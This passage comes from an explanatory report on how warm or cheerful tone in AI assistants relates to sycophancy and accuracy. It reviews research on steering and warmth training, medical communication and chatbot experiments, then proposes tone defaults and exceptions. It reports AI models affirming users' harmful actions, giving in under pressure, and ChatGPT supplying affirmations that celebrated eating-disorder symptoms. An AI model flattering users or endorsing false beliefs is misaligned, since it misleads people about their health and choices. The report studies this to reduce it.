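The trade-off may be avoidable. Steering moves a model back and forth along one line, while training can change it in many other ways. The unsteered reply to the painter was already fairly kind and truthful. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to act like a "trusted advisor" who disagrees warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both qualities.

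The result for the happy vector is the most direct evidence here that cheerfulness itself can encourage agreement with false beliefs. But the vector represents happiness in general, whether the user's, the assistant's or a fictional character's, so adding it may change both how the model interprets the user's message and the tone of its reply. The calm vector also had a similar effect, although a calm reply needn't be cheerful. Removing exclamation marks therefore might not make an assistant less sycophantic.

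Anthropic's training had also moved this model away from cheerfulness, so training doesn't always make assistants more cheerful. The finished model showed less activity in the "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors, and more in the "reflective" and "gloomy" ones, than it did before it was trained to be an assistant.

#### The trade-off in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the warmth training on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest test, Pulipaka and colleagues put eight widely used models through 500 simulated conversations. In each, a user sent five messages and adapted the pressure to the model's replies, for example by insisting or mentioning their own experience. The models tended to give in as the conversation went on. Models that the researchers told to prioritise accuracy became cold and dismissive.

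The same trade-off appears in different models, with written instructions instead of steering. The failure rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers built two scenarios for each slot and preferred one that another model had failed. They also didn't vary warmth or cheerfulness directly.

### Whether models tilt text towards good news

An assistant can mislead without stating anything false if it makes a mixed situation sound encouraging. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, notes that several earlier studies reported a "positivity bias", a tendency for language models to write in a more positive tone than people do. It warns that a rewrite could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

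Direct measurements are less consistent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays revised by people with essays revised by language models, counting words associated with different emotions. People's revisions usually changed each count by less than 5%. The models raised positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%. With typical increases, an essay with 20 positive words and 10 negative ones would end up with about 29 and 13. The ratio of positive to negative words would rise only from 2 to about 2.2, so the essay would become much more emotional but only slightly more positive.

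Summaries can even be less positive than the original text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change when models summarised Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5, and in 21% by a small Microsoft model. These are old models, and product reviews may be unusually enthusiastic, but the result is evidence that summarising doesn't always make text more positive.

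Models may be worse than human experts at resisting optimism in their sources. Medical researchers sometimes *spin* their results, presenting an unclear finding as a success. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 language models on summaries of medical trials and found all of them more susceptible to spin than human experts were. The models also repeated some of the spin in plain-language summaries for the public. They could usually recognise spin when asked, and suitable instructions reduced its influence. A plain-spoken assistant could pass on such optimism as easily as a cheerful one.

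None of these studies tested whether assistants soften bad news about a user's own life. The warmth experiment gives a reason to suspect that they do, because its instructions for rewriting replies called for "gentle comfort", especially with challenging information. A reply to the student who failed her exam could state the pass mark correctly and still lead her to overestimate her chances.

### Testing an assistant before changing its tone

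Standard tests mostly ask neutral questions, which can make an assistant look safer than it is. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) put questions about cancer treatments to 14 models, changing only a few words between versions. Unsafe responses rose from 5.1% when the wording agreed with the medical evidence to 14.4% when it contradicted the evidence. Some of the increase came from requests for promotional text, since an advertisement for an unproven remedy is more dangerous than one against it. The study didn't vary the models' tone, but it shows why tests should include users with mistaken beliefs.

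Testing how a change of tone affects a model's answers requires at least three versions of each question. The example is about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "I was talking to a friend about this. Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" |
| Sad | "Everything has been going wrong lately. I was talking to a friend about this. Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" |
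| False belief | "I was talking to a friend about this. Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin? I told her it's fine." |

A fourth version could combine sadness with the false belief, since that produced the largest average gap after warmth training. The test then has five steps:

1. Collect questions with checkable answers that resemble what users really ask, including plenty whose true answer is unwelcome.
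2. Decide in advance how large a rise in errors would stop the change.
3. Put every version to the assistant in its old tone and its new tone, keeping everything else the same.
4. Have people, or a language model that people have checked, mark the replies without being told which tone is which.
5. Compare the error rates separately for neutral, sad and mistaken users.

The comparison by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues shows that if the new tone comes from fine-tuning, the company should also train a version on the same conversations without changing their tone. Otherwise it can't tell whether the warmth or the fine-tuning itself caused a loss.

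#### How many questions to ask

Suppose the old tone gives wrong answers 20% of the time and the new one 27.4%, a rise as large as the average in the warmth experiment. If each tone gets its own separate set of questions, the number needed in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.199) / 0.074², which gives about 515 questions for each tone. The neutral, sad and false-belief versions each need that many.

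Testing both tones on the same questions requires fewer questions than using a separate set for each, because those answered correctly or incorrectly under both tones drop out of the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the two differ. If the new tone turns 10.4% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the error rate still rises by 7.4 points, but about 190 questions are enough to detect the rise. More questions are needed if answers change more often in both directions.

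Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 22%, would take about 6,500 questions per tone if each tone had its own set. With 515, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a rise of nearly 5 points, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't prove that a tone is safe. Showing that sadness widens the gap is also much harder than showing that there is a gap. Detecting a widening from 7.4 to 11.9 points would take about 2,850 separate questions for each combination of tone and user.

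#### What to count as an error

A test's marking rules can hide the problem it is meant to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues told their automated marker to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one. That is reasonable for trivia, but it would also pass a reply that opens with "It's great that you're looking after yourself!" and mentions bleeding in its last line. Pulipaka and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the conclusion to be easy for the user to find. A company should score correctness and clarity separately.

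Studies should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because for a user asking about warfarin, a refusal is unhelpful but much safer than a cheerful wrong answer. In the earlier version of the warmth study, the original Llama-70B declined to answer medical questions 633 times, and the warm version only 50 times. The researchers left these refusals out of the error rates. If the original model tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, this made it look more accurate than it was.

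Markers should also score the replies for harshness or coldness. Results from Sofroniew and colleagues and from Pulipaka and colleagues both suggest that a company could otherwise fix the errors with an assistant that tells a frightened painter the truth while insulting them.

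## How optimistic wording changes what users believe and decide

A reply that contains no false statements can still leave the user with a false belief. In chatbot experiments, agreement and one-sided facts have changed people's beliefs much more clearly than a friendly style has. People also tend to rate hopeful or agreeable messages higher, even when a plainer message would have served them better. Researchers have studied this problem longest in medicine, where a false belief can affect how a patient spends the last months of life.

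### Hopeful patients and their choices

In *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) studied 917 adults in five American hospitals. All had advanced lung cancer, or colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The patients overestimated their chances of living another six months, while their doctors' estimates were quite accurate.

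Patients who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment over comfort care, compared with patients who saw at least a 10% chance of dying sooner. If 40% of the less hopeful patients had wanted life-extending treatment, for example, about 63% of the more hopeful ones would have wanted it. Among patients who put their chances of living six months above 90% when their doctors put them at 10% or less, the odds ratio was 8.5, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 24. Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment, but they were no more likely to be alive after six months once the researchers allowed for known differences in prognosis.

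The study didn't randomly assign patients to be hopeful, so it can't prove that hope changed their choices. A patient already determined to fight the disease may convince herself that her odds are better than they are. Aggressive treatment isn't necessarily a mistake, but a patient who chooses it because she thinks she'll probably survive might choose differently if she knew her real chances.

Doctors' silence about bad news may affect what patients believe more than their optimism does. *Patient-oncologist communication in advanced cancer* (Robinson, Alexander and colleagues, 2008) analysed recordings of 141 patients talking to 51 oncologists. The oncologists made an average of 3.3 optimistic statements and 1.2 pessimistic ones per conversation. Patients were more likely to agree with their oncologist's estimate of the chance of cure if the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic statement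 (odds ratio 2.59). Optimistic statements made no detectable difference. Robinson and colleagues suggest that doctors can emphasise what is hopeful as long as they also state the bad news clearly.

Patients can misunderstand some effects of treatment and not others. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of inoperable lung cancer, patients and oncologists had similar expectations of symptom relief and quality of life. But the patients' average expectation of a cure was 81 out of 100, and the oncologists' was 44.

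Optimism can also help people engage with their treatment. Patients interviewed for *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care* liked positive messages that came with an explanation of their own symptoms and how the treatment would help. An assistant could likewise explain why a plan should work, rather than just promise that it will.

### Why hopeful messages win on ratings

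Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 people with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a doctor spoke to the same patient, who had already received several kinds of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. Both doctors made five empathetic statements and used the same body language. One said explicitly that there were no further treatment options, while the other gave vague information about possible future treatments if she became stronger.

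Patients rated each doctor's compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). After their first video, the median score was 19 for the optimistic doctor and 26 for the other, a difference of about d = 0.54. After both videos, 57 patients preferred the optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference. Sixty-three patients found the optimistic doctor trustworthy, and 39 found the other trustworthy. Before watching, the patients had expressed no clear preference for optimistic over realistic information.

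The actors swapped scripts for half of the patients, so the result isn't due to one actor's charm. But the scripts differed in content as well as tone, so the result shows that people like a doctor who offers hope, not that they like a cheerful voice.

This matters for training on ratings because raters, like Tanco's patients, judge an assistant's replies before anyone knows how things will turn out. Of the 79 patients with a preference, 72% chose the optimistic doctor. If raters favoured optimistic replies as strongly, the reward gap in the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe would be ln(57/22), or about 0.95. With β = 5, a model whose replies were half optimistic at the start would end up giving optimistic replies about 99% of the time.

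Ordinary raters are probably less drawn to hope than people with a fatal illness. In the sets of ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, agreeable replies led by at most 11 points. But people can be satisfied and still seriously misunderstand their situation. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, more than 80% of patients receiving palliative chemotherapy, which isn't meant to cure, believed it might cure them. Patients in the study still rated communication with their oncologists very favourably.

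Learning the outcome may change how people rate an optimistic doctor. In a follow-up trial, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome* (2018), patients read that the treatment had gone badly. Their view of the doctors' compassion didn't change, but they became less likely to choose the more optimistic doctor for themselves or their family.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar conflict in AI models. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was the best at sticking to correct answers under pressure. Instructing the model to be extra agreeable didn't significantly improve its ratings. The versions also didn't differ significantly in how often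 people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Does a good mood make people gullible?

Cheerful wording might also mislead people by improving their mood. According to *feelings-as-information* theory, associated with the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people treat their mood as evidence about their situation. They look closely when a bad mood suggests that something is wrong, and rely on first impressions when a good mood suggests that all is well. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* applies this to spotting lies. It predicts that sad people will attend more to what someone says, which is the better guide, and happy people more to how the person looks and moves.

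Forgas and East tested a similar prediction in *On being happy and gullible* (2008). They put participants in a good or bad mood, then showed them interviews with people who denied a theft, some of whom were lying. Participants in a bad mood were more sceptical and better at detecting deception than those in a good mood.

Being more sceptical doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Suppose judges watch ten liars and ten honest people. Happy judges might disbelieve four of the liars and two of the honest people, while sad judges might disbelieve six of the liars and four of the honest people. The sad judges catch more liars, but both groups are right 12 times out of 20. General suspicion could harm someone using a mostly accurate assistant more than it helps her.

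In *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics*, Forgas reviews experiments on several other kinds of credulity, such as accepting misleading information and seeing meaning in random material. Positive mood increased all of them. Forgas is the claim's main proponent and mostly reviews his own experiments, so this is weaker support than replication by other researchers. Their results are mixed, though one independent experiment did find that happy interviewers caught fewer lies than sad ones.

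Stalder and Cook retested another of Forgas's findings, from 1998, that happy people are more prone to the *fundamental attribution error*. This is the tendency to explain what people do by their character when their circumstances explain it better. They suspected that participants in the usual test can tell which answer the researchers expect, and that happy people might be especially willing to give it. They instead used a quiz in which one person asks the questions and another answers. The asker looks more knowledgeable, but only because of the role. A happy mood increased the error, but only among participants who were already having a good day. Stalder and Cook also point out that Forgas later found that a happy mood reduced one form of the error.

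Even if the theory is right, an assistant's tone probably doesn't improve people's moods enough to make them much more gullible. Researchers in these experiments set out to change people's moods, whereas warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial left people only 2.5 points out of 100 happier than cold ones did.

### Models that take the user's side

An assistant can change a user's beliefs more directly by giving its opinion of her. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, thousands of messages in which people described what they had done or might do. They compared how often models and humans explicitly affirmed those actions.

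For ordinary requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's actions 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also affirmed 47% of actions that were harmful, dishonest or otherwise problematic, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

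News reports often repeat the paper's summary that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a gap in percentage points, so it understates the relative difference. On requests for advice, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side. Only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a side, so roughly a quarter of all its replies explicitly affirmed the user. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers counted the other replies in different ways, and the models still affirmed people more than humans did. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for today's leading models.

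Many of the affirming replies weren't cheerful. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a person who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A user watching for exclamation marks and compliments would miss this kind of flattery.

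Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined a conflict where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between affirming and critical replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
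|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

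The comparison makes affirmation look more powerful than it may be in ordinary use. According to the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues told the critical model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap therefore comes from condemning one group rather than affirming the other. They had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also chose ambiguous situations for the live chats, so some of the people who came away more certain that they were right may well have been right.

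### One-sided facts and overconfidence

Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots can also make people's political views more extreme and more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effects. The agreeable chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on traits like intelligence and empathy. People saw these chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

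The third experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the person or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme and certain attitudes, and validation was the main cause of people's enjoyment. If this holds more widely, praise such as "What a thoughtful view!" hardens an opinion less than three accurate statistics that all support it.

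A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how true statements can mislead. Someone learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". The actual rule is "any increasing numbers", so a helper who offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 as further examples is telling the truth, but each example makes the guesser more confident in the wrong rule. To discover the mistake, the guesser needs an example like 1, 2, 9, which fits the rule but not the guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a rule-discovery experiment of this kind with 557 people, which compared feedback that confirms a guess, feedback that can disprove it, and feedback from an ordinary GPT model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite the paper as evidence that using AI may increase people's tendency to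 seek confirmation.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they decided alone. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

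This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions some things a person hasn't thought of. People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, though it didn't push people further apart than they were without a chatbot. People also found that version less useful and enjoyable.

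These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming model with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic model with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be better than nothing and still worse than honest advice. Honest advice is the relevant alternative for someone choosing how an assistant should talk to users. People may also be less open to correction about a fight with their sister than about a stock-market forecast.

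Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery or validation helped people take in unwelcome information and found none. Their result does not support the common defence of an upbeat tone, that it makes criticism easier to accept.

### Agreement without the cheerful style

Two experiments varied agreement and style separately. In the first of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", without changing its content. Whether a reply affirmed the user had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on either.

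The 95% confidence interval for the effect of agreement on how right participants felt extended about 0.3 points either side of the estimate, and the interval for style should be about as wide. A friendly style could therefore have had an undetected effect of a few tenths of a point, but not one close to the two-point effect of agreement. However, friendliness isn't the same as optimism, and no participant in this experiment read a reply meant to cheer them up.

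Sun and Wang came closer to an upbeat tone in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025). They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. The chatbot was also either complimentary, with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", or neutral. People's attitudes didn't change significantly overall. Sun and Wang then counted the people whose initial opinion had held steady or grown stronger:

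| Chatbot | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 68% | 73% |
| Presented both sides | 60% | 57% |

Agreement seems to matter more than compliments here too. But each group had only about 56 people, so the five-percentage-point gap between the agreeing chatbots amounts to about three people. The test of tone was also weak, because participants rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81 out of 7).

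People found the chatbot's agreement less authentic when it came with compliments, and several complained that it would agree with anything. Agreement in a neutral tone seemed more genuine, and one man thought the chatbot agreed with him because he was "making good points". If a company removes the compliments from a sycophantic assistant but leaves the agreement, users may find the assistant more convincing.

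### One 30% chance, told three ways

Suppose a user with long-term back pain asks about an operation that relieves the pain in 30% of patients like her. All three replies below give the correct figure. The last column is a prediction, since nobody has tested these particular replies.

| Tone | Reply | What she may believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | "Great news! This operation brings real relief to 30% of patients like you, and you could be one of them. Stay positive!" | It will probably work. |
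| Neutral | "This operation relieves the pain in 30 of every 100 patients like you. In the other 70, the pain continues." | It probably won't work. |
| Warm but plain | "I'm sorry the pain has gone on so long, and I wish the odds were better. This operation relieves it in 30 of every 100 patients like you. In the other 70, the pain continues. Shall we go through what else you could try?" | It probably won't work, but there may be other options. |

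In the cheerful reply, "Great news!" encourages the reader to think of 30% as a good chance. The reply never mentions failure, although a careful reader can subtract 30 from 100. If Robinson and colleagues' results apply here, leaving out the other 70 patients misleads readers more than the enthusiasm does, and adding a sentence about them would correct much of the false impression.

Whether the false impression matters depends on how close she is to changing her mind. Suppose she values relief from the pain at 10 points and subtracts 4 for the risks and weeks of recovery. The operation is worth having if its chance of success is above 40%. At the true 30%, her expected result is 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1, so she should decline. If the cheerful reply leaves her thinking the chance is about 50%, the result becomes 10 × 0.5 − 4 = +1, and she has an operation she would otherwise have refused. Someone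 in worse pain, who values relief at 20 points, would choose the operation either way.

The warm reply gives her the same odds as the neutral one and acknowledges what she is going through. It may still get a lower rating than the cheerful reply. In Tanco's study, patients found the less optimistic doctor less compassionate, even though he made just as many empathetic statements as the other.

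## Choosing the tone: defaults, exceptions and user controls

The evidence so far favours an assistant that uses friendly wording, shows little enthusiasm unless the situation calls for it, and offers only as much optimism, praise and agreement as the facts support. Nobody has tested this complete policy against alternatives, so the procedure below combines findings about its parts. The order of the steps matters because a company that starts by telling a model to "be friendlier" has already made several decisions without noticing.

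### Five controls instead of one

A request for a friendlier assistant could mean any of five changes.

| Control | What it changes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Signs of friendliness and care | Low to moderate |
| Enthusiasm | Exclamation marks, emoji, excited wording | Low |
| Optimism about outcomes | How likely success sounds | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Praise | Favourable remarks about the user or her work | Only if specific and deserved |
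| Agreement | Whether the assistant endorses the user's beliefs and plans | Only where she is right |

Warmth and enthusiasm are mostly style, so a company can adjust them as it likes. The other three traits involve claims that can be true or false. "You'll pass next time" is a forecast, and "this is a strong essay" is a judgement that a teacher might dispute. An optimism slider would therefore let users make the assistant's forecasts less accurate.

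A reply can be high on one control and low on another. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check her plan for a café. An enthusiastic but pessimistic reply would be "Ooh, a fun one! The plan needs 200 customers a day, though, and the café next door gets 80, so I'd expect it to lose money." A calm, warm and far too optimistic reply would be "I know how much this café means to you, and I'm sure it will work."

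The controls are harder to separate inside a model. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened Claude's "happy" vector, the model also became more sycophantic. After changing one control, a company should have people rate a sample of replies on all five. If a change meant to increase warmth has also increased praise, the company needs to revise the instructions or training examples.

Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. These settings cover only the first two rows of the table, which is sensible as long as increasing the warmth doesn't also make ChatGPT agree with users more.

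### Choosing a default

A cheerful default is popular, at least at first. Patients preferred the doctor who offered hope, and Kirk and colleagues' participants were in a slightly better mood after chatting with a friendlier model. Most requests are also routine, such as converting a recipe, and a little cheer does no obvious harm there. But a default has to suit people whose situation the assistant doesn't yet know, and cheerfulness is the hardest tone to excuse when the user turns out to have lost her job. The small lift in mood also faded with use, and people's emotional health was unchanged after a month of friendly conversations.

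A neutral default is safer for accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models made at most slightly more mistakes than the originals, and sometimes made fewer. People in the month-long trial rated cold models about as helpful as warm ones and came to find them more engaging. However, a neutral assistant can ignore much of what a person has told it, and users may react badly to a model that seems cold, as OpenAI has found.

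In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying users go back to GPT-4o. About a week after the launch, it made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

This is weaker evidence against a neutral default than it appears. The people who complained had got used to GPT-4o and lost it overnight. Newcomers might not have minded GPT-5's manner, and some people who disliked it at first might have warmed to it after a few weeks. The remedy was also odd, because "Good question" is untrue praise when an assistant writes it in reply to an ordinary question. OpenAI could have made the model warmer by having it take more account of what users had told it about their circumstances.

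OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five more changes to the style of its everyday chat models between January and May 2026. One in January made the default personality more conversational, one in February made replies "more measured and grounded in tone", and one in March cut down on teasers like "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

A warm but plain default keeps the best-supported part of friendliness, acknowledging what someone feels. Marigold found that people with low self-esteem are as receptive to this as anyone else. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly style also didn't make people surer that they were right when the content stayed the same.

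There are two good objections to a moderately warm default. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so accuracy should be tested before and after any change of tone. And in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm model, so moderation isn't automatically safe. But their model also shared invented experiences and tried to form a bond. An assistant can be considerate without claiming to have had a childhood or to have missed the user. Users would probably become less attached to such an assistant, though nobody has tested this.

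The best default also depends on the product. In a coding tool or a legal search engine, a neutral tone is probably better, because users write little about their feelings and read many replies. A vocabulary game for children could be cheerful, since a wrong answer does no harm and there are real successes to praise.

### Writing the exceptions

No default suits every message, so the next step is to list the situations in which the assistant should depart from it.

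| Situation | Change from the default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Drop the enthusiasm and acknowledge the feeling first | "That sounds frightening, and you've been dealing with it alone." |
| Bad news | State it early and in full, then turn to what can be done | "The new roof will cost more than you've saved. There are two ways to spread the cost." |
| Grief | Leave out silver linings and lists of tips | "I'm so sorry about your brother. I can draft the message to his friends, if that would help." |
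| Anxious preparation | Plan for what could go wrong | "If the projector fails, which three slides could you explain without it?" |
| Good news | Match the user's excitement | "You got the flat, after eleven viewings! When do you move in?" |

#### Distress

When a user is distressed, a sensible approach is for the assistant to acknowledge the feeling first, then ask questions or give information, and reframe the situation only if the reframing is specific, true and wanted. Experiments haven't established that this order works best, but there is a practical argument for it. An acknowledgement takes one sentence and is worth having even if the user leaves straight afterwards. A good reframing requires facts about the user's life, which the assistant usually has to ask for.

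An assistant should acknowledge the user's feeling without affirming the belief behind it. OpenAI added examples of this to its rules in October 2025. If someone writes that her colleagues are all laughing at her, "That sounds humiliating" is a safe reply, while "How cruel of them" treats as fact something that may not have happened.

Whether the assistant should ask a question or give information depends on the message. A person who asks how to report a stolen passport needs the answer, and asking how she is coping would only delay it. If a person hasn't asked for anything, one question about what kind of help she wants is better than three suggestions.

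A reframing should be specific, true and wanted, which rules out most stock encouragement. "Everything happens for a reason" isn't specific, and nobody can know whether it's true. A reframing counts as wanted when the user asks for another way of seeing things or accepts an offer of one.

#### Bad news and grief

The main risk with bad news is that an assistant will leave it out or bury it. In the recordings of cancer consultations, patients' estimates were closer to their doctor's when the doctor had made at least one pessimistic statement. An assistant can be as gentle as it likes around such a statement, but it has to include one.

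Someone with a serious diagnosis may not want every number at once. In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should think and behave, Anthropic suggests gently finding out how much the person wants to know. An assistant following this advice can wait before giving survival figures, but it can't imply that they are better than they are.

The constitution also has an example about grief. Someone's pet has died of an illness that could have been treated if caught in time, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. It would be false to say that nothing could have been done, but Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. Both remarks are positive reframings, and they pass the test for distress because they are true, they fit the owner's situation,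 and the owner invited them by asking.

#### Anxious preparation and good news

If a user is nervous about something she can prepare for, helping her plan is safer than telling her she'll be amazing, and it is useful even if she isn't a defensive pessimist. Repeated requests for reassurance need a different exception. The assistant should answer once, and if the user rewords the same question, say that it has already answered and that another answer may not help for long.

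A plain default tone can be too flat only when the user shares good news. A user who writes "I GOT IT!!!" about a job offer and receives a paragraph about notice periods will feel let down. The assistant should celebrate the news and ask about it before raising practical points.

An assistant should check that a user's news is good before matching their excitement. While the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use, someone posing as a user with an eating disorder described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating them. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied them. The message was upbeat, so matching its mood produced a dangerous reply. The assistant's enthusiasm should depend on the event, because a user's excitement is only partial evidence that the event is good.

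### When low mood is only a suspicion

Few people say they are depressed. Suppose someone writes at three in the morning, "can you redo my cv again, doesn't matter which version tbh". She may be in despair about her job search, or she may just be tired and typing quickly.

If the assistant wrongly assumes that she is fine, it might reply, "Absolutely! Let's land you that dream job!" At best this will irritate her, and at worst she will be desperate and feel that nobody has noticed. If it wrongly assumes that she is low, it might write, "It sounds as though you're feeling hopeless. Have you thought about talking to someone?" She then has to defend her state of mind to a program when she had asked for a CV. If this happens often, she may stop mentioning anything personal.

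Even a good detector of low mood will usually flag more users who are fine than it misses users who are low. For example, if 50 users in 1,000 conversations are in a low mood, a detector that spots 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will miss 10 users who are low and flag 95 who are fine. About 70% of the users it flags will be fine. These numbers are invented but plausible.

The response to a flag should therefore do little harm if the flag is wrong. The assistant can drop its enthusiasm and stock encouragement, do the task especially well, and leave an opening that is easy to ignore. When returning an edited CV, for example, it could write, "Here's a tighter version, with the warehouse job first because it matches the advert. Applying again and again can be a slog. If it would help, I can choose the version each time so you don't have to." The second sentence gives a despairing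 user a chance to say more if she wants to, and a user who is only tired can ignore it and take the CV.

A warm but plain default makes it easier to adjust the tone for a user who seems unwell, because there is less cheerfulness to remove. If a very bubbly assistant suddenly changed its tone, the user would infer that the system had classified her as unwell.

The threshold should be much lower for hints of suicide or other immediate danger. The assistant should ask directly and give details of crisis services, since a needless question takes a safe user only a few seconds. OpenAI handles this partly by detecting signs of acute distress and sending that part of the conversation to a model trained to respond to it, according to its October 2025 notes. The new model needs access to the earlier conversation, or the user will have to explain herself again while in distress.

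An assistant also shouldn't carry a suspicion about a user into later conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on OpenAI's latest rules for its models, explains that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should either ask or state its assumption when a matter is unclear or sensitive. If an assistant stored "user is depressed" after one bleak message about a CV, it might still be treating her as fragile six months later. The note "user said she is tired of job applications" would be accurate, and it would be clear when it was out of date.

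### Putting the tone into the model

The technical method matters only at this point. A company has four main options, and each tends to fail in its own way. A *system prompt* is a set of hidden instructions the model receives before every conversation.

| Means | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Quick to write, change and withdraw | The tone drifts, or users talk the model out of it |
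| Fine-tuning | The tone holds without reminders | Something else changes along with it |
| Steering vector | Precise doses | The dose stays the same when the situation changes |
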